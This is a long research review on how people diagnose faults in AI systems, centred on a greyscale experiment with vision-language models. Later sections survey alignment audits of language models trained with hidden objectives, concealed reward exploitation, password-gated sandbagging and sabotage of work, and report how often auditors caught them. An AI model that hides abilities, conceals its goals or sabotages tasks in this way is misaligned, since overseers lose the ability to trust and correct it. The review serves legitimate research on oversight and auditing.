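Comparing the two groups of participants has a similar strength, because both judged the same items. The explanation group also answered three questions about the explanation's quality before rating the system's abilities. Those questions drew attention to how badly the explanations fitted the pictures, so they should have lowered the ratings if they had any effect. Yet this group rated the failing systems higher than the other group did.

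The comparison assumes that the two groups were alike at the start, which random assignment would ensure. Sieker and colleagues recruited both groups through the same platform with the same filters, but they describe two separate experiments and do not say that participants were randomly assigned between them. Within each group, they divided the items into four lists that mixed systems, picture types and colour conditions, so no system's ratings depended on a single set of raters who might have been unusually harsh or lenient.

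### Every wrong answer came from a grey picture

Because of the selection rule, the colour and greyscale conditions also differ in whether the system's answers are right or wrong. A participant who noticed only that an answer was wrong would lower her ratings on the same items as one who had worked out that the system was colour-blind.

Participants rated colour slightly below the other abilities on the grey items. This could be because they diagnosed the fault, or because of how the questions were worded. If a system gives a wrong answer about "large yellow shiny objects", a participant may suspect its colour vision simply because the question mentions yellow, and might suspect it just as much if the system had seen the yellow but miscounted. Questions about the computer-generated scenes mentioned colour far more often than those about photographs, and the gap between colour and the other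 abilities was indeed larger for the scenes. The experiment included no errors with causes other than the missing colour, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Researchers could fix this by adding wrong answers, such as miscounts, that a system gave when shown the colour picture. If ratings for colour fell as far after a miscount as after an error caused by missing colour, participants would be reacting to the error alone.

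The added errors should be about as obvious as the original ones. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) found that people's ratings of a simulated AI that marked people near railway tracks depended partly on how understandable its mistakes looked to a human. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off an AI tool more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. The evidence is mixed, so it is safer to match the errors.

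Correct answers from grey pictures would be just as useful. Most questions don't depend on colour, so these answers make up most of what a user of a colour-blind system would see. Explanations might also help most here, because a correct answer alone gives the user no reason to suspect a fault, but an explanation that calls a blue cube red could reveal it before it causes an error. The selection rule excluded every item on which this could have happened.

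### Participants had no single system to learn about

The researchers told participants that they were assessing "an AI system", and the rating form referred to "the AI", but the answers came from four separately trained models, since NLX-GPT had one version for photographs and another for scenes. Each model received both colour and grey pictures. If the lists were balanced, each participant saw about four grey items from any one model, mixed in with 28 other items.

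Seen as a single system, "the AI" got half its answers right and recognised colours on some pages but not others. A participant who concluded that it was unreliable with colours, as with everything else, would have described what she saw quite accurately.

Sieker and colleagues mixed the items so that participants would not get used to one style of answer. This makes sense if each rating should be independent of the others. After ten answers based on colour pictures, a participant might react to the first answer based on a grey one because its style was different, without having understood the fault. But a mental model is a belief about how a system behaves across many cases, and people form one by getting used to the system. Mixing the items therefore prevented much of the learning that the researchers wanted to measure.

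Studies that used only one system did find that people learned about it. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, participants became much better at predicting a system's failures after 50 practice questions with feedback. Each participant did only one task, because familiarity with the system would have carried over to a second. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people saw their trivia partner's score after each set of 12 questions, but still took four to six sets to make most of the change in their opinion of the partner. Both studies gave people many more questions to learn from than the four grey items in the greyscale experiment.

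People may need practice with an AI system before they benefit from knowing its faults. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) compared people who used an AI system with people who also received descriptions of its behavior, including where it tended to fail. On a task involving reviews, the two groups started with similar accuracy, and the descriptions helped only after several rounds.

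Participants' opinions of one model may also have affected their ratings of another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and visual question answering. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. For each additional 10 points in a person's rating of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their rating at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. If beliefs carry over from grammar checking to travel planning, they probably also carried over between NLX-GPT and PJ-X, which participants had no reason to tell apart. That would have made the ratings of different systems and conditions more alike.

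People may also judge a consistent fault more mildly than a mixture of faults. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. For some, it repeated the same failure, such as not closing its gripper, while for others it froze once, put a piece in the wrong place once and failed to grip once. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the failure was always the same. The study didn't test whether people could name the cause, but its results suggest that participants in the greyscale experiment might have rated one permanently colour-blind system higher than the mixture they saw.

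Giving each participant one system, with or without colour, from start to finish would largely remove the researchers' worry, because the style of the answers would never change. The experiment would need more people, since each person would contribute to only one condition.

It would also need a group with an unaltered system, to show how many people call a system colour-blind when it isn't. People can see patterns that don't exist. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried out their own tasks, they found it easy to read too much into the explanations and "hallucinate patterns".

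### One wrong answer rarely identifies the fault

Suppose a system gives the wrong answer to "How many red cubes are there?" The question requires it to recognise colour, recognise shape and count. A participant believes that exactly one of these abilities has failed and has no idea which, so she gives each a probability of 1/3.

Bayes' rule tells her how to revise these probabilities. She multiplies each one by the chance of seeing this result if that ability had failed, then rescales so that the three add up to 1. Say that a system lacking an ability it needs answers wrongly 80 per cent of the time. Then:

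P(colour failed | wrong answer) = (1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.8) = 1/3

She has learned nothing from the answer about which ability is missing, because the answer was equally likely under all three possibilities. She can narrow it down by asking the same system more questions. The percentages in the table are rounded and based on the assumption that a system with all the abilities it needs still answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time.

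| Question | Abilities needed | Answer | Colour failed | Shape failed | Counting failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many red cubes are there? | Colour, shape, counting | Wrong | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| How many cubes are there? | Shape, counting | Right | 69% | 15% | 15% |
| What colour is the only object? | Colour | Wrong | 95% | 3% | 3% |

The right answer in the second row is informative because its probability was 90 per cent if colour was the missing ability and only 20 per cent if shape or counting was. This reasoning works only if the same system answered all three questions in the same condition. In the greyscale experiment, the next item might come from another model or from a colour picture, so the participant would often have been right to keep their estimate near 33 per cent.

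Real people also change their minds more slowly than in the table. Within each task, participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues revised their beliefs about accuracy at about half the rate Bayes' rule prescribes. If the same were true of diagnosis, a participant would put the probability that colour had failed at 51 per cent after the second question and 70 per cent after the third, instead of 69 and 95.

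Giving every ability a similar low rating may therefore have been reasonable, but uncertainty explains the similarity better than it explains the low scores. Suppose a participant would give 5 to a working ability and 1 to a failed one, and weights each score by its probability. With a one-in-three chance of failure, she should rate each ability 3.7. Even if she started with a 50% chance of failure for each ability and thought several could fail at once, a wrong answer would raise each chance to 4/7 and lower her ratings to 2.7. The answer-only group's averages for colour, shape, material and scene were lower still, between 1.7 and 2.3.

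One possible reason is the wording of the form, which asked for ratings "based on the answer". Participants may have rated how the system did on that item instead of what it could do in general. One failure may also have lowered their opinion of all the system's abilities, as Kelly and colleagues observed with trivia.

Educational testing has the same difficulty when a pupil wrongly answers a question that requires several skills. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves that, in a common statistical model of such tests, some combinations of skills can't be distinguished unless each skill has at least one question that requires it alone. When questions that require several skills are unavoidable, *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) recommends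 combining the skill of interest with basic skills that most people have. For a test of colour vision, this would mean asking about the colour of an object that the system is sure to recognise.

Too many questions of this kind would make the test trivial, since people would easily notice that a system keeps naming the wrong colour. A realistic set would include a few of them among questions that need several abilities.

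### The form mentioned colour on every page

Participants rated whether the AI "correctly recognizes colors" for every item, so they read that statement 32 times, plus once in the example beforehand. The experiment therefore measured whether people blamed colour recognition when a form listed it as a possible problem. Someone overseeing an AI at work usually has no such list and has to think of the possibility herself.

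Research on fraudulent emails faces the same problem. According to *Creative Persuasion*, people who know that a study is about phishing tend to raise more false alarms, so its researchers told participants that they were studying how people manage email. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails* lists as a limitation that its participants knew the aim of the research.

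Some evidence also suggests that prompting matters less than one might fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Mummolo and Peterson of more than 12,000 people, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the effects of the experimental treatments. That study concerned differences between groups, however. Both groups in the greyscale experiment saw the statement about colour, so the prompt alone can't explain why their ratings differed. It could still have made more people in both groups think about colour.

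The form may also have made explanations look less useful than they are. The answer-only group singled out colour more than the researchers expected. If the form had already suggested colour to these participants, they had less to learn from explanations.

A better form would start with an open question, such as "Is there anything this system seems to be bad at?", and show the list of abilities only on a later page, from which participants can't go back. Researchers should ask the open question once, after a participant has seen many answers, because asking after every item would suggest that something is wrong. Similarly, Han and colleagues never told participants which features of a translation might signal an error, then asked at the end what participants had learned to look for.

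Müller collected written reasons much more often, after each of 48 sequences of images in the first experiment. Sessions lasted between 45 minutes and two and a half hours, which few online participants would accept. Participants also gave a numerical rating before they wrote anything, and a test of unprompted noticing would have to ask for the writing first.

### Removing colour may have damaged other abilities

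Sieker and colleagues report no test of whether the system could still recognise materials without colour, so participants who rated this ability low may have been right. The researchers assumed it was unaffected when they predicted that the explanation group's ratings of abilities other than colour would stay more stable. On photographs, participants rated material about as low as colour, but without such a test nobody can tell whether they misjudged the system.

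Researchers could test what the altered system can still do and also create a second defect for comparison. If people correctly identify whether colour or material is missing, they are telling the two defects apart, even if each alteration also does some damage to other abilities.

### How far do the results apply to real oversight?

Sieker and colleagues had some reason to doubt explanations in more complex applications. A radiologist who oversees a diagnostic system can't always see the right answer at a glance, as participants could with a photograph of a lawn, and real faults are often less obvious than colour-blindness.

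But the participants also lacked advantages that a professional overseer would have. An overseer may work with one system for months, find out later which of its outputs were wrong, and compare notes with colleagues. She has also had training, and her mistakes have consequences for her. The participants were paid online raters who saw 32 items from a mixture of systems and, as far as was reported, received no feedback. Nobody knows whether these disadvantages outweighed the ease of the task, so the result can't serve as an upper limit on how well overseers would do.

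Experience in a field may also cause new errors of judgement. Müller showed participants a video stating that the railway AI could only detect people and couldn't assess danger. Even so, their ratings depended most on where people stood in relation to the tracks. The participants weren't railway staff, but they knew that trains can kill people, and they judged the system partly on an ability it was never supposed to have. Staff who know more about the dangers might do this even more.

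Errors were also far more common than in most workplaces. Half of the items had wrong answers, which keeps people alert. Phishing studies often use the same even split, although most people receive far fewer fraudulent emails than genuine ones. With one error in 200 answers, an overseer would have much less evidence about the cause and more reason to stop looking.

Real weaknesses are often harder to describe than a missing ability. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) lists the quirks of an older system that answered questions about pictures. When asked about the colour of a small object, such as a drinks can, the system sometimes named the most prominent colour in the whole scene. About 49 per cent of the time, it also settled on an answer after only half the question. A rating for colour, shape, material or scene would not describe either fault well.

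All the explanations came from systems that had learned to imitate examples. Other kinds of explanation have had different effects:

- In a study of Eurovision songs, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Fewer of these people followed the AI's prediction than of those who saw no explanation.
- Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, highlighted the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a system guessing a person's age. This made no significant difference to people's accuracy or trust, even when the highlighting was random.
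- In the speech translation study, Han and colleagues showed some participants the system's transcription of the French, which offered clues to where an error came from and helped them learn its weaknesses. Highlighting the errors directly raised accuracy but encouraged people to rely on the highlights.

The transcription may be the most relevant of these for colour-blindness, because it came from the speech translation model itself. The equivalent for a picture would be to show participants the image the system received, which would immediately show them that it was grey.

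### Which conclusions survive?

The best-supported conclusion is that these explanations raised people's ratings of failing systems, including ratings for colour. The selection of items, the mixture of systems and the wording of the form affected both groups alike, so they can't easily explain the difference in ratings.

The published significance tests overstate how certain this is, because they treat each participant's ratings as independent. Each person rated 16 grey items on average. In the worst case, each person's ratings would all be identical, so each group would contain 80 independent opinions instead of about 1,280, and the standard error would be four times as large. The difference for colour, which is about 7.9 standard errors based on its p-value, would shrink to about 2.0, on the borderline of significance. The differences for the other four statements would shrink to between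 2.3 and 3.0. Real participants varied their ratings from item to item, so the true figures should be higher. The remaining doubt is whether the two groups were comparable.

These explanations did not make the missing colour obvious to people judging a mixed series of answers. The experiment doesn't show that people can't diagnose a missing ability, since they never had a stable system to diagnose. The fall in all the ratings doesn't show poor judgement either, because a single wrong answer usually has several possible causes.

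### A better experiment

An improved version could use computer-generated scenes and a current model. The program would draw each scene from a list of objects, so researchers could have it redraw the scene with one property removed. To remove colour, it would draw every object in the same grey but keep the shine on the metal ones. To remove material, it would draw every object in matt rubber but keep the colours. Participants would always see the original scene. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would test the model on questions about one property at a time, to confirm that the change impaired only the intended ability.

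The experiment would use three versions of the system (unaltered, without colour and without material), each shown with or without explanations. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of these six groups for the whole experiment. Anthis and colleagues also used six groups, with 577 people in total.

1. Participants see 40 questions with the system's answers. Every version gets 28 right and 12 wrong. For the two altered versions, eight of the errors come from the missing property and four have other causes.
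2. They answer the open question about what the system is bad at. People who don't know which group a reply came from score the replies.
3. They bid on 20 new questions, half of which depend on colour and half on material.
4. They rate the separate abilities.

The bidding follows the method that Anthis and colleagues used. A participant states the most she would pay for the system to attempt a question, and a correct answer earns her 50 cents. The computer then draws a random price. If her bid is at least that high, she pays the random price and the system answers. Her bid affects whether she buys but not the price, so her best strategy is to bid what the attempt is worth to her. If she expects the system to be right 70 per cent of the time, that is 35 cents.

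The next table shows invented average bids for two possible outcomes.

| Version of the system | If people diagnose the fault: colour questions / material questions | If people only notice errors: colour questions / material questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30 / 30 cents | 30 / 30 cents |
| Without colour | 15 / 35 cents | 30 / 30 cents |
| Without material | 35 / 15 cents | 30 / 30 cents |

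A single number can summarise the result:

D = (material bid − colour bid, without colour) − (material bid − colour bid, without material)

If people diagnose the fault, D is (35 − 15) − (15 − 35) = 40 cents. If they only notice errors, D is zero. A general habit of suspecting colour would affect both altered versions and so cancel out. The researchers would calculate D separately for people with and without explanations. If D were higher with explanations, that would mean the explanations helped people find the fault, while a lower D would mean the explanations misled them. To test whether any fluent text raises the ratings, another group could receive explanations written for other scenes, much as Chu and colleagues used random highlighting.

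The differences may be smaller than those in the table. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen the tool fail on 10 per cent of tasks bid an average of 27 cents, and those who had seen it fail on 50 per cent bid 21 cents. The gap would have been 20 cents rather than 6 if participants had expected the same failure rates to continue and bid accordingly. However, they also had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill. A hundred people per group might therefore be too few to detect a modest effect of explanations, and the researchers would need a pilot study to choose the number.

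## How does it compare with training a defect into the model?

Researchers can put the fault into the system itself, through its training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), instead of altering its input. A system that fails on a grey picture works normally again as soon as it receives a colour one, whereas a fault in the weights remains whatever the input. That fault may also leave traces in the system's explanations, because the same training shaped them.

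Most experiments of this kind teach the system something it should not have learned, such as a false cue to the right answer or a habit of flattering users. People then have to work out what the system has picked up, rather than which ability it has lost.

### Quality testers for dog classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) grouped faults by whether they enter a system through the training data, the weights, or the input at the time of use. Greyscale conversion is a fault of the input. The researchers planted all three kinds of fault in a system that sorts dog photographs into ten breeds. They then asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells such systems.

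The researchers planted a false cue by giving each breed its own background in the training pictures. Every beagle stood in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in snow, so the classifier could do well by recognising only the scenery. A second classifier learned from random breed names, and a third had its final layer reset. For the last faulty condition, the researchers gave a normal classifier pictures of breeds it had never learned.

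Participants saw the pictures, the predicted breeds and heat maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. They rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median rating, with the mean in brackets, for three ways of making the heat map.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
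| False background cue | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

Participants were uncertain about the classifier with the false cue, and some still recommended it. They rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The classifier that had learned random names got median ratings of 1 or 2. Participants probably didn't see wrong breeds from the classifier with the false cue, because the researchers tested it on dogs in their usual backgrounds, where it should have been right.

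With two of the three methods, the false cue lowered the mean rating by 1.5 to 1.8 points, and most participants said the heat map did not highlight the part they expected. With Integrated Gradients, however, the faulty classifier scored slightly higher than the normal one. Since everyone saw heat maps, the study can't show how people would have rated the classifiers without them. Some participants may have noticed that all the beagles were in canyons.

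### Does it help to know what to look for?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a condition without explanations. They also randomly divided 200 people into two groups and told only one group about possible false cues.

The cues in this study were a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each linked to one class. To confirm that a classifier had learned a cue, the researchers took pictures without it that the classifier had placed in some other class, then added the cue:

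spurious score = pictures that switch to the linked class ÷ all pictures tested

If a tag made 180 of 200 pictures switch to "beagle", the score would be 0.90. The researchers counted a classifier as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. This test is the equivalent of a manipulation check for a trained-in fault.

The study tested two other kinds of explanation besides SmoothGrad heat maps. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a feature chosen in advance, such as floppy ears. The other kind lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. Each cell of the table gives the median rating of the normal classifier, followed by that of the faulty one.

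| Explanation | Untold group | Told group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Heat map | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can use such explanations to detect a visible false cue only if they already know about it, and that even then most of the explanations don't help much.

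The medians are also consistent with the warning making people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two classifiers apart. With concept scores, the faulty classifier's median rating was one point below the normal one's in both groups, and the told group's medians were one point lower for both classifiers. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

The researchers' automatic measurements support part of their conclusion more clearly. They scored how similar each heat map was to an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For the faulty dog classifiers, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 when the cue was a tag but only 0.30 when it was a blur. However, the heat maps for a normal classifier scored 0.73 on pictures with the tag, even though that classifier did not rely on it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned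 almost nothing about whether the classifier was faulty.

Concept scores have a different limit, since the method can only test features that somebody has thought of. When the researchers left the false cue off the list, the scores for the other features looked similar for faulty and normal classifiers. The greyscale participants were between the told and untold groups, because their form asked them to rate colour recognition among other abilities but did not warn them of a fault.

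### A game-playing agent that failed in certain situations

People have also diagnosed a planted fault and worked around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, players used two groups of five marines to defend a base against waves of enemies. They could control both groups or hand one to an AI agent.

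Druce and colleagues made the agent fail in about a third of the waves. In certain situations it stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. One agent did this whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. They call the agents "poisoned" but don't explain whether they used training or an added rule. Either way, the fault was in the agent rather than in its input.

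The researchers measured how participants performed alone, with the agent before any explanation, and with the agent after one. The explanations came from a separate program, CAMEL, which modelled how features of the game affected the agent's actions. Participants understood the agent better and scored higher after the explanations, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them. Some players used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quarter so that the agent would keep fighting. This required knowing when the agent failed and acting on that knowledge.

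Druce and colleagues do not state how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is. Participants also received a good deal of teaching along with the explanations. An experimenter led a tutorial, and participants read explanations aloud, described what the explanations meant, and compared examples of good and bad play. Charles River Analytics, the company behind CAMEL, says the four-year DARPA contract was worth close to $8 million, so few developers could copy the whole effort.

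Even with this help, some participants still had wrong ideas about the agent. Some dismissed it as terrible after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. Several described the agent as scared or overwhelmed.

Several differences could explain why the result was better than in the greyscale experiment. These players worked with an agent whose fault followed a fixed rule, and they had a reason to learn when it failed. CAMEL's explanations were also based on how the agent responded to changes in the game, while the greyscale systems had learned to imitate human explanations.

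### Audits of language models with hidden faults

Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on language models, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another, usually made up of specialists or AI agents, tries to find it. The searchers know there may be a fault, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with the ratings of people who had no warning.

In an early example from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams searched the model, and three found the hidden objective. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent later succeeded in 42 per cent of its attempts at the same challenge. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game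 Model Organism* (2025) and describe its odd habits, which included recommending films and writing numbers with needless decimals.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested far more models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into versions of the open model Llama 3.3 using four combinations of training methods, which gave 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

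With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which had the model continue many varied texts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best tools that used only its output. The training method mattered just as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

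In some failures, the agent noticed something odd but misdiagnosed it. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries of its conversations described this directly. The agent read the summaries but reported sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

Training also affects how much a system reveals about itself. Many of the *AuditBench* models at first disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. Models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour still disclosed it more readily than models that had learned only from examples of it. Researchers who train a fault into a system can therefore vary how much it discloses and test how people respond to explanations that reveal more or less.

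*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study run with the UK AI Security Institute, is the closest of these audits to removing an ability. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless a password was present, and prepared three models without this fault. To prove that a faulty model was underperforming, the password had to raise its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. Like the colour picture in the greyscale experiment, the password let researchers run the same model with and without its fault.

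The searchers, a team of three or four people, spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They missed one of the faulty models and judged all three sound ones faulty. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model faulty. The sound models had harmless oddities, such as switching languages, that made them look suspicious.

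*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on an easier task. Three of the five models tested had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but had not been trained to hide it. One researcher with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours.

The agent's own report and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were not visible in summaries and averages covering about 2,100 conversations per audit. The researcher found the examples by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

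A newer method may make the search easier. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that light retraining on a small fixed dataset can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method's creators have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

### Choosing between the two routes

Researchers can be more certain that a fault is present when they put it in the input than when they train it into the model. Converting a picture to greyscale removes its colours, whereas training produces a tendency that researchers then have to measure. Under the threshold Adebayo and colleagues used, a classifier could ignore the false cue in almost 15 per cent of cases and still count as faulty.

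Training a defect into a model may only hide the ability. In the sandbagging audit, retraining the faulty models on a single correct example restored their full performance. If participants in such an experiment said that the model couldn't do the task, they would be describing its behaviour accurately, but the model would still have the ability.

Both methods can have side effects, but training makes them harder to contain because it changes weights that the system also uses for other things. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the models trained to sabotage work related to Anthropic also sabotaged some unrelated coding work. Even the two models without the defect misbehaved more than the released version of Claude, and the auditors suspected one of them for a while after it gave a misleading report. The best safeguard is a comparison model given the same kind of training without the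 defect. When only the input is altered, the unchanged system already provides that comparison.

Greyscale conversion takes almost no work beyond running each question twice. To train one behaviour into a model for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues generated either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, then trained each model again to stop it from disclosing the behaviour. The extra work is easier to justify if others can reuse the result, and both *AuditBench* and the replication of the 2025 model are public. AI agents can also search the same model afresh many times, which people can't do once they know the answer.

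A trained-in fault persists without any help from the researchers, so an overseer could use the system for weeks, ask her own questions and test her suspicions. Participants in the greyscale experiment could do none of this because of how the experiment was designed, but altering inputs does not rule it out. Researchers could install a filter that turned every uploaded picture grey before it reached the system, then let users question the system freely.

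Whether altering the input or training in a defect is more realistic depends on the fault. A broken camera or an empty database field damages the input, so altering the input imitates it well. Other faults come from training, such as one in a real hip-fracture detector, mentioned by Adebayo and colleagues, that relied on which scanner had taken the image. Planting a background cue in the training data imitates that kind of fault fairly well.

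Deliberate training can also make a fault unrealistically easy or hard to find. *AuditBench* warns that narrow retraining may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained to underperform may be harder to catch than models that come to do so by accident. The success rate in these audits is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would find a natural fault.

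For behavioural faults, a hidden instruction could combine some advantages of both routes. Treutlein and colleagues created much of their training data by instructing a model to sabotage its work, then removing the instruction and training on the responses. An experiment with ordinary users could skip the training and keep the instruction, hidden from users. This would be cheap, easy to reverse, and affect every answer. The researchers would still have to check that the system followed the instruction consistently and didn't reveal the instruction in its explanations.

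## How does it compare with writing errors into the answers or simulating the AI?

Researchers can also control only the mistakes that people see, without changing the system's input or training. They can write errors into finished work or script an imaginary AI that fails according to a rule. Alternatively, they can use the errors that a real system makes on its own. These methods differ from the greyscale design mainly in whether the errors have anything in common. People can work out what a system can't do only if its failures follow from the same limitation.

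### Errors written into finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers catch mistakes in code an AI agent wrote for them. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a blatant defect in another, and had a silent defect in the third. The blatant defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem, while code with the silent defect passed the checks.

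Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their code, but they were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The table shows how many people fixed each silent defect and how confident they were, on a five-point scale, that their final code met every requirement.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence |
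|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
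| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Overall, participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one (79 per cent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower for missed defects than for fixed ones, so asking these programmers how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had fixed a defect.

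Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have worked better. Sixteen people fixed one of their silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate a missed defect.

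Participants rarely missed a defect because they hadn't checked at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those the test exposed the defect. They recognised what the result meant in 30 cases and repaired the code in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

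The choice of test mattered for finding the refund defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 16.7 per cent for beginners to 39.1 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57.1 per cent for advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so their percentages represent roughly 2 defects out of 12 and 8 out of 14. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

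### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed. Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether such a failure made people more careful afterwards. Overall it didn't seem to, since participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects before the blatant one in the same round and 40 per cent of those after it.

Timing may have mattered, however. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after the blatant one, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the group with the gap had only six people, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

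A weakness of the overall comparison is that half of the silent defects counted as "before" a visible failure also came after an earlier one. Everyone did the tasks in the same order in both rounds, so they had all encountered a visible failure by the second round.

Before the second round, participants also saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They did extra checks about as often, but the checks were better aimed and they understood the results more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement. One participant said the first-round results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Planted errors can make people more watchful than they would be at work, much as the greyscale form may have made people think about colour.

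These fix rates count only hits, so they can't show how well the programmers told good code from bad.

### What inserted errors leave out

Researchers who write an error into the output know where it is and what would correct it. They don't have to wonder, as in the greyscale experiment, whether removing colour also damaged the recognition of materials. But the six silent defects were unrelated, so finding the missing refund taught a programmer nothing that would help her find the error with back-to-back classes, and there was no missing ability for her to name.

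Anthis and colleagues did give their inserted errors a pattern. Their participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with forks. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams.

Bids fell as errors increased, but they did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and failures on complex ones (25 cents). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never followed news and stories about AI did bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

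These figures average each person's bids over all the new diagrams, so they measure how much people trusted the tool overall, but not whether those who had watched it fail on complex diagrams expected it to fail on them again. Comparing each person's bids on simple and complex diagrams would test that, and would come close to testing diagnosis.

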